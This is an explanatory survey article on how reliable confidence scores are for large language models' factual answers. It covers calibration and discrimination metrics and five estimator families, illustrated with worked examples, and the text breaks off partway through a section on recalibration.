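# How reliable are confidence estimates for the factual answers of large language models?

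## What a factual confidence score means and how it is judged

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It answers factual questions in much the same fluent tone whether the answer is common knowledge or made up. A factual confidence estimator is a procedure that produces a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an answer or a factual statement is to be true. If the score is reliable, a doctor, a lawyer or another program can act on the answers that are probably right and check the rest.

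Asking a model whether it is sure does not establish whether its answer is correct. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) records an exchange in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave a false answer about a book. When asked how confident it was, the model apologized and gave a second false answer, crediting *The Jewish Cookbook* to Jamie Feldman when Leah Koenig wrote it.

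Knowing how often a model is right overall doesn't help a user much in finding its wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two imaginary models that are both right 90% of the time. One has low confidence on the 10% it gets wrong, so a user can find those answers. The other's errors look exactly like its correct answers. A benchmark that counts only right answers would give both models the same score.

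### What there is to build a score from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

$$P(a \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_T \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1})$$

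This product is a flawed confidence score for a fact because it is the probability of one string, and the same fact can be written as many strings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model asked for the first US president, which can divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Neither string has the full probability of the answer, and the longer one is less probable merely because its product has more factors. A popular misconception can also be a very probable string.

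Token probabilities are turned into an answer by greedy decoding or sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a question gets one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability (at a "temperature" setting of 1; other settings sharpen or flatten the odds), so ten runs can produce ten different answers. To compute the probabilities, each layer of the network produces hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. A confidence estimator may use token probabilities, agreement among samples, hidden states, or a number the model writes when asked how confident it is.

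Which of these estimates a person can use depends on their access to the model. Someone who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can read everything the model computes. A customer of a commercial service often sees only text, though some services also return token probabilities. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had only the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out, but for five open models could also train small classifiers on hidden states. A hospital that uses a commercial service may therefore be unable to run the estimator that did best in a research paper.

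### P(True) and P(I know)

"How confident is the model?" can mean two different things, and Kadavath and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, gave each a name. P(True) is the estimated probability that a particular statement or answer is true. P(I know) is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. (P(True) is also the name of a prompting method that reads the probability off the word "True".)

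Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, illustrate the difference between P(True) and P(I know) with capitals. "Paris is the capital of France" should get a high P(True) and "Sydney is the capital of France" a low one. P(I know) applies to the question "What is the capital of France?", without a proposed answer. They consider only single facts, such as "The Louvre is in Paris". They exclude "The Louvre is in Paris, which is in France" because it combines two facts, and a single score for both would be hard to interpret.

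Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as conditional probabilities. Let $c = 1$ mean that the answer is correct. Leaving out any reasoning the model writes before it answers, their definitions come to

$$P(\text{I know}) = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad P(\text{True}) = P(c = 1 \mid x, a)$$

where $x$ is the question and $a$ a given answer. Suppose a model, sampled ten times on the capital of Australia, produces "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. An ideal P(True) is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. An ideal P(I know) is about 0.7, which is the average of the P(True) values over the answers the model tends to give. So a low P(I know) does not condemn the answer in hand, and a high one does not vouch for it.

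Researchers use different targets for P(I know). Kadavath and colleagues use the share of sampled answers that are right, so the target for the Australia question would be 0.7. Mahaut and colleagues, for simplicity, check only the greedy answer and record 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the greedy answer is "Canberra", their target for the same question is 1. Two papers can therefore report different P(I know) results for the same model just because their targets differ.

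P(I know) is available before the model starts its answer, so it takes little compute, and a system can use it to decide whether to look something up first. P(True) is available only after the model has answered, but it can take that answer into account. In Kale's tests, the confidence models stated after answering was generally somewhat better than the confidence they stated beforehand.

### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

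The distinction between confidence and uncertainty causes more confusion, partly because much of the field ignores it. Lin and Trivedi (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use "uncertainty" for the spread of the answers a model might give to a fixed question, and "confidence" for how sure the model is of one particular answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, define confidence as a function $s(x, a)$ of a question $x$ and an answer $a$, and uncertainty as a function $u(x)$ that depends only on the model's whole distribution over answers.

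Spread and error often occur together, since a model that gives widely varying answers usually lacks the information needed to answer correctly. But either can occur without the other. If asked to name a French city, a model may give ten different cities in ten samples, all correct. It may also give the same wrong date ten times. Using a measure of spread as a confidence score assumes that such cases are rare.

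An uncertainty value also need not lie between 0 and 1. Hu and colleagues point out that it is not a probability of being right, and that researchers therefore usually check only how well it ranks questions by risk. Converting it into a probability, such as "this answer is 80% likely to be true", takes another step, which requires more data and can introduce new errors.

### Calibration

A single fact is true or it isn't, so no single answer can show that a score of 0.8 was correct. The score gets its meaning from many answers taken together. An estimator is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a score of $t$, a fraction $t$ are right:

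$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $p$ is the score, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even with a calibrated estimator, three in ten of the answers that score 0.7 are wrong.

Every measure below needs only a score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. The label can be wrong. If the reference answer is "New York City" and the grading program rejects "NYC", a confident correct answer is recorded as a confident error and counts against the estimator. For this reason, PopQA, the question set that Mahaut and colleagues use for P(I know), lists synonyms for each correct answer.

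In a hypothetical example, an estimator scores ten answers. It gives five of them 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and two of those are right.

| Score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups ("bins") by score, takes the gap between average score and share right in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

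$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

For the ten answers, ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$, where zero is best. ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, so *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed gap, which is the average score minus the share of answers that are correct. Here the gap is $0.75 - 0.6 = +0.15$, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

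ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Applied to ten answers, that rule puts each answer in its own bin and raises the ECE from 0.15 to 0.39, although the scores and answers are the same. Bins that are too wide can lower the ECE by letting errors cancel. If all five of the 0.9 answers had been right, the scores would be too low in that group and too high in the other, and merging the two groups into one bin would cut the ECE from 0.15 to 0.05. The choice of bins matters less with thousands of answers, but an ECE reported without its binning rule is still hard to compare with others.

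The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

At 0.9, the four right answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total over the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.225.

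The Brier score is useful because overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty. If an answer's real chance of being right is $q$, the expected penalty for a confidence score of $p$ is $(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. However, the leftover term $q(1-q)$ depends on how hard the questions are, so a low Brier score can simply mean that the questions were easy. An estimator that gives every answer the model's overall accuracy $a$ as its score gets $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time but 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time.

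### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the size of the numbers. The standard measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is a relic of radar engineering and the idea is much simpler. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher score. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. A coin flip gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Ties earn half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out:

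$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the scores of a random right and a random wrong answer. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, hence 24 pairs. In 12 of them the right answer has the higher score, 10 are ties, and in 2 the wrong answer comes out ahead. That makes $(12 + 5)/24 = 17/24$, or about 0.71.

Many papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of answers scored at or above a threshold that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that score at or above it. The AUPRC summarises precision over all thresholds. It is often computed as average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the recall that threshold adds. A threshold of 0.9 gives a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/6, and a threshold of 0.6 gives a precision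 of 6/10 and a recall of 1, so average precision is $0.8 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \approx 0.73$.

An AUPRC of 0.73 has to be compared with the AUPRC of random scores, which papers sometimes leave out. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this baseline equals the share of positive cases. Here that share is 0.6, so 0.73 is a modest gain. In the P(I know) tests of Mahaut and colleagues, models answered between about 11% and about 27% of questions correctly. An AUPRC of 0.4 would be more than three times chance for the weakest model and about one and a half times chance for the strongest. The AUPRC also depends on which class counts as positive. If errors are the positive class, the same ten scores give an average precision of 0.55 against a chance level of 0.4, while the AUROC stays the same.

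The AUPRC also depends on the software used to compute it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular packages on one classifier of blood cells and got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. The packages differ in how they join the points of the curve, especially when many cases share a score. Models that write out their confidence tend to favour a few round numbers, so ties are normal. For the ten answers, a package that starts the curve at a precision of 1 and joins the points with straight lines would report 0.83 instead of 0.73.

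### Perfect calibration with no information

If all ten answers instead get the score 0.6, the ECE falls from 0.15 to 0, because six of the ten are right. The AUROC falls to 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. The estimator is now perfect by the most widely used measure of calibration, but its scores no longer help tell right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, as do Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense.

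The Brier score does register the loss, going from 0.225 to 0.24. The reason lies in a decomposition that *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions, into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With the answers grouped by score, it reads

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} (p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

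where group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with score $p_k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $\bar{y}$ is the share right overall. The original scores give $0.025 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225$. The constant score removes the calibration penalty of 0.025 but also the 0.04 that the estimator earned by telling a better group from a worse one.

The opposite repair is more useful. It keeps the two groups and changes their confidence scores from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.4, the share of answers in each group that were right.

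| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Relabelling of this kind requires only a set of answers that someone has checked for correctness. It does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. Weak discrimination is therefore the more serious of the two defects. If a model's right and wrong answers get about the same scores, relabelling cannot separate them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a result close to this, with no clear separation between the confidence that models assigned to their right answers and to their wrong ones.

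### What high-stakes use requires

A user who has to decide what to do with an answer needs a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers the threshold accepts, and the error rate that counts is the one among those accepted answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \theta\}}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge \theta,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : p_i \ge \theta\}}$$

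Accepting only the answers with a score of 0.9 gives 50% coverage, and 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. Accepting all ten answers raises coverage to 100% and the error rate to 40%. The ten scores allow only these two options, so a user who can tolerate 5% errors has to refuse every answer, which an AUROC of 0.71 does not show.

The threshold for accepting an answer without a human check depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss $L$ and a check uses resources worth $r$. Accepting an answer that has probability $p$ of being right gives an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, so it makes sense to accept only when $p > 1 - r/L$. If $L$ is 100 times $r$, the threshold is 0.99. The estimator's accuracy near the top of its range then matters most, but averaged metrics can obscure errors there. If answers scored at 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, the user gets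 ten times as many errors as expected. Yet if those answers make up a tenth of the total, they add only 0.009 to the expected calibration error (ECE).

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that the consequences of accepting or rejecting a case are often hard to quantify. They instead fix an acceptable error rate and accept as many cases as possible within it. (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse, fixing the coverage, or share of cases accepted, and minimising the error rate.) Using image classifiers on a standard test, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while accepting almost 60% of the images. A case counted as correct if the true label was among the program's top five guesses. The guarantee had a 99.9% chance of holding, provided new images came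 from the same source as the old ones.

For medical or legal questions, "dependable" should mean a result of that form. The error rate among accepted answers must be known, which takes far more than a handful of checked cases. If 20% of the answers a threshold accepts are wrong, a sample of five will still contain no errors about a third of the time. Model developers provide little help with this. Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of major releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Coverage must also be high enough to be useful, since an estimator can reach any error rate by refusing nearly everything, which leaves people to do the work.

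Finally, both figures must hold on new questions, including questions unlike those used to set the threshold. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(I know) classifier on trivia, then applied it to arithmetic, computer code and story completion. The scores still partly separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated on the new tasks. Someone who had picked a cutoff using the trivia questions would not have known what share of errors it let through on the code.

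## How the five kinds of estimator compute a score

Suppose a user asks a model which king granted a charter to Velmark, an invented town, and the model answers "King Harald II". An estimator can score that answer from the probabilities of its words, from the probability of a word such as "True" when a second prompt asks whether the answer is correct, from a confidence that the model writes out, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. The scores below for this answer range from 0.43 to 0.95.

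Scoring by word probabilities is the oldest of the five methods. The other four took their present form for language models in a few papers from 2022 and 2023, which tested models far weaker than today's.

### Sequence probability

The simplest estimator multiplies the probabilities of the words in the answer. Real models split many words into several tokens, but to keep the arithmetic short, let each word here be one token. If the model gave "King" a probability of 0.9, "Harald" 0.6 and "II" 0.8, the score is

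$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.432$$

The model already computes these probabilities to answer, so anyone who can read them can get the score with almost no extra computation. If a service hides them, a user can ask the question repeatedly and count how often each answer comes back, but this requires extra runs.

The usual remedy for the product's penalty on long answers is to take the geometric mean of the $T$ word probabilities, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

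$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})\right)$$

For "King Harald II" this gives $0.432^{1/3} = 0.756$. Dividing by length assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, say this is only sometimes roughly true. In their tests, dividing by length made a large difference on a reading-comprehension dataset with answers of mixed length and none on trivia, where nearly all the answers were short.

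Both versions still depend on the wording. If the model had written "It was King Harald II", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the two extra words, the product would have fallen to 0.39 and the geometric mean would have risen to 0.83.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, conclude that sentence probability can help to choose between two similar sentences but cannot by itself establish whether a sentence is true. In OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, "The Earth is flat" was nearly 18,000 times as probable as "The world is round and rotates". The false sentence is shorter, and it probably occurs many times in the training text. A single typo in the name of the basketball player Kevin Durant made a true sentence about him more than a hundred billion times less probable.

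The same calculation can give a P(I know) score before the model answers. Mahaut and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the words in the question, which measures how probable the question's wording is under the model. The assumption is that models do better on familiar questions.

If someone can list the possible answers in advance, the wording problem nearly disappears. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, so that each answer was a single letter with a single probability. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format across BIG Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. But the probabilities reflect only how the options compare with each other. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. The format also doesn't suit open questions,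 where the user has no list of options.

### The probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues turned the open question into a choice between two letters. The model first answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "True", so it comes from a single token regardless of the answer's length.

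Suppose that for "King Harald II" the model gives "True" a probability of 0.56 and "False" 0.24. The other 0.20 is spread over tokens that do not answer the question as posed, such as "The" or "It". Normalising removes them:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{0.56}{0.56 + 0.24} = 0.70$$

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) normalise in this way in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, while Mahaut and colleagues use the log-probability of "Yes" alone. The choice can change how answers rank as well as their scores. For example, a second answer with probabilities of 0.50 for "True" and 0.05 for "False" ranks above the Velmark answer when the scores are normalised, because its score is then 0.91, but below it when they are ranked by the raw probability of "True".

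In the original experiments, models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters judged their own samples on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and code. With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding up to twenty examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than ranking. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. For instance, a model judging whether "James Monroe" was the third US president would also be shown that two of its other samples said Thomas Jefferson. This worked better for short answers than for long ones. Answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than the rest, and the gap was wider for larger models.

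The method's built-in weakness is that the same model writes the answer and judges it. Whatever made a false answer probable can also make "True" probable when the model judges it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had less trouble judging samples from smaller models. Some models also favour either "true" or "false". OPT-6.7b favoured "true" so strongly that, in one comparison, Azaria and Mitchell divided the probability of "true" by that of "false" and classified a statement as true only if the ratio was above average.

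The second prompt requires a second run of the model. This run is usually faster than the first but still takes considerable time, according to *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library of such estimators. A user also needs the token probabilities, or enough repeated runs to estimate them.

### Stated confidence

A customer who sees only the model's text can still ask it to state its confidence as a number. In the example, the model writes "95%", so the score is 0.95. Of the five methods, this one requires the least work from the user, and its score is the least tied to anything that can be checked. The model generates "95%" in the same way as it generates "King Harald II", so the number reflects how often its answers are right only if training happened to link the two.

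*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The problems were of 21 types, each divided into narrow sub-types, such as additions with a given number of digits. The researchers measured how often GPT-3 was right on each sub-type, then trained it to write that percentage after its answers, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples. The labels were crude, since a trivially easy multiplication could get a low confidence because most problems of its type were hard for the model.

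They tested the trained model on other kinds of problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for the best constant guess from the training data and 0.37 for the probability of the answer's words. On multiplication and division the order reversed, with 0.155 for stated confidence, 0.153 for the constant and 0.104 for the word probabilities. So the first demonstration that a model could state a calibrated confidence had mixed results, and it tested arithmetic rather than facts about the world. The trained model also seemed to write only percentages that had occurred in its training labels.

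A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, without the special training. The basic prompt asks for only the best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. Some variants ask for the probability in a second turn, and others offer phrases such as "Almost certain" instead of numbers. The researchers converted these phrases to probabilities using a survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase suggested to them.

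In the most useful variant, the model is prompted for several candidate answers, each with a probability, and the most probable one is kept. The model that wrote 95% for Harald II might, if asked for three possible kings, write 70% for Harald, 20% for Olaf and 10% for Sven. Tian and colleagues took the idea from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they first have to consider alternatives.

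They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. These are ChatGPT's expected calibration errors (ECE):

| How the score arose | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

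Asking for four guesses cut the error on science questions by about three quarters but hardly changed the ranking. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage on those questions was 0.752 for agreement and 0.763 for four stated guesses. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration. On popular misconceptions, even the best estimates in the table are off by 20 percentage points on average.

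Xia and colleagues cite 2024 work by Xiong and colleagues under two of the five families, for asking a model to write down its confidence and for comparing its repeated answers to varied prompts. The two methods are easy to combine, since a user who sees only the model's text can use both.

### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Instead of asking for a number, an estimator can put the same question to the model many times and compare the answers. Ten samples for Velmark might come out like this:

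| Answer as written | Times | King it names |
|---|---|---|
| King Harald II | 4 | Harald II |
| King Harald the Second | 1 | Harald II |
| Harald II | 1 | Harald II |
| King Olaf | 3 | Olaf |
| King Sven | 1 | Sven |

The exact words "King Harald II" appear four times, about what their probability of 0.432 predicts. But six of the ten answers name Harald II, so the agreement score is 0.6. The score differs from 0.432 because it also counts other ways of writing the king's name, and because of chance. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error over ten answers is about 0.15, so another ten could easily give 0.5 or 0.7.

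A program needs a rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one group if each entails the other, given the question. The comparison has to include the question because an answer like "Harald II" is not a claim on its own. The program takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none fits. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise entailment, to make these comparisons, and checked 300 of its outputs by hand. It was right about 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on reading comprehension.

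Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the answers are over the groups. With $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to question $x$ has meaning $c$,

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Someone with token probabilities can estimate $P(c \mid x)$ by adding up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group. Someone without them can use the share of samples in the group, a variant that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found to work about as well. For the Velmark samples,

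$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is computed with natural logarithms. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when they all have different meanings. Without grouping by meaning, the five strings in the table have an entropy of 1.42, more than a third of which comes from different ways of writing one king's name.

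Other ways of summarising the ten samples give different scores. If the four dissenting answers had named four different kings, agreement would still be 0.6 but semantic entropy would be 1.23. Mahaut and colleagues instead average an entailment score over all pairs of answers. With a perfect entailment detector, 18 of the 45 Velmark pairs would match, giving a score of 0.40.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest model's ten samples for a trivia question had 1.9 different meanings on average when it answered correctly and 3.9 when it answered wrongly. Semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings did nearly as well, at 0.79. The best sampling temperature was about 0.5. Lower temperatures produced too little variety to measure, and higher ones produced too many bad answers.

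The method became widely known through a paper by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature*. They ran six open models on five question sets, and semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against about 0.69 or 0.70 for ungrouped entropy, P(True) and a classifier on hidden states. They also adapted the method to longer text. A program split each of 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. It then measured the spread of GPT-4's new answers to those questions.

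Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib may give the right protein on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples named Olaf and Olaf were wrong, agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, the best scores possible.

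*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains this blind spot mathematically. The total uncertainty about an answer has two parts. One is the spread of answers from a single given model, which semantic entropy measures. The other is uncertainty about whether the model's weights are the right ones. Estimating this second part means averaging over many other models that the training data would also support, which is very hard for models with billions of parameters.

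Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a British television service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The program treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer. The larger practical drawback is the extra computation needed to generate ten answers instead of one and then compare them.

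### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token and returns a score. In its simplest form it computes a weighted sum and passes it through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the weighted sum for "King Harald II" is 0.4, the score is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. Azaria and Mitchell used a slightly bigger classifier, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units before the logistic step. Either kind takes effort to train but adds almost nothing to the time a model takes to answer.

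Researchers choose which layer to read by trial. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the last layer mainly handles predicting the next word and the early ones handle low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle of the network to the end. The 20th of 32 layers worked best in OPT-6.7b, and the 16th worked best in Llama 2, a later model from Meta. When they used sentences OPT had generated instead of the prepared ones, the 28th layer worked best, and they had no good explanation for the change. Among later papers, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries six layers for each model, and *LUMOS* (2026) tries many and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. Picking the layer on the test statements themselves would make the probe look better than it is.

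Choosing the token is easier. A model that processes text from left to right computes each hidden state from the words up to that point, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. The probe estimates P(True) if that token ends a statement or an answer, and P(I know) if it ends the question.

The training examples then need labels. For P(True), Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". To check that the probe had not merely learned the subject, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. For P(I know), the labels depend on the model, so each model needs its own set. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to every trivia question. If 20 were right, they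 added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set.

They trained with the cross-entropy loss. For a score $p$ and a label $y$ of 1 or 0, it is

$$\ell(p, y) = -\big[\, y \ln p + (1 - y) \ln (1 - p) \,\big]$$

The loss averaged over those 30 copies is lowest at $p = 20/30$, so training pushes the score towards the share of right answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole language model along with the classifier, which takes far more computation than training a probe alone. On trivia questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter version was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

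Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified 71% of the prepared sentences correctly for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly, OPT classified no more than 56% correctly on any topic, even with a few solved examples from that topic in the prompt.

The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had written. About half of these sentences were true, but the probe classified about 70% as true. At the 28th layer, its accuracy was 64% with the usual cutoff of 0.5. The researchers then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cutoff, 0.88, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The order of the scores was therefore more informative than their size. A probe's scores are fitted to the statements it was trained on, so among other statements that score 0.60, the share that are true can be quite different from 60%.

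Burns and colleagues' Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe without labels, which are expensive. According to Mahaut and colleagues, it uses yes-or-no questions and trains the probe to separate the model's representations of the two contradictory answers. Burns and colleagues reported results only slightly below those of probes trained with labels. But knowing that two answers contradict each other doesn't establish which is true, so something else has to determine which side of the separation corresponds to true answers. Azaria and Mitchell object that the method requires rewriting each statement as a question, running the model on two versions of it, and having training data from the same topic as the test. They put its gain over asking the model directly at about 4%, compared with nearly 20% for their own probe.

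### Seven numbers for one answer

The five families have now produced seven numbers for "King Harald II".

| Estimator | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Product of word probabilities | 0.432 | How probable this exact wording is |
| Geometric mean | 0.756 | The typical probability per word |
| P(True) | 0.70 | The weight on "True" against "False" in a second prompt |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | The number the model wrote |
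| Agreement | 0.60 | The share of samples that name the same king |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 nats | The spread over kings; higher means less certain |
| Probe | 0.60 | Resemblance to true statements in the probe's training data |

A program that accepts answers scoring at least 0.7 and sends the rest to a person would accept this one if it used the geometric mean, P(True) or stated confidence, but not if it used the product, agreement or the probe. Semantic entropy rises with uncertainty, so a program that used it as a confidence score by mistake would accept the answer because its entropy, 0.90, is high.

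All seven scores are calculated correctly, but none is the probability that Harald II granted the charter. The two scores of 0.60 match only by coincidence, because one is a frequency among the model's own answers and the other is a probe score based on labels for unrelated sentences. Answers with 0.60 agreement might be right 80% of the time, and answers with a probe score of 0.60 only 45% of the time. Someone has to check a batch of answers to find the actual rates.

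### Recalibration on held-out questions

Recalibration uses such a batch to convert raw scores into probabilities. The batch contains questions that played no part in building the estimator, along with the score and correctness of each answer. Recalibration fits a function from score to correctness on this batch, then applies it to new scores. The raw scores can be percentages or other quantities, such as semantic entropy in nats.

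Platt scaling fits two numbers, a scale $A$ and a shift $B$:

$$g(s) = \sigma(A s + B)$$

If a score $p$ is already between 0 and 1, it is convenient to let $s$ be its log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. Correcting the scores of the ten answers in the previous section then only requires adding a constant to $s$. The answers scored 0.9 were right 80% of the time, and those scored 0.6 were right 40% of the time. In odds, the scores are 9 and 1.5 but should be 4 and 2/3. Both are too high by a factor of 9/4, so $A = 1$ and $B = \ln \frac{4}{9} \approx -0.81$ correct them exactly.

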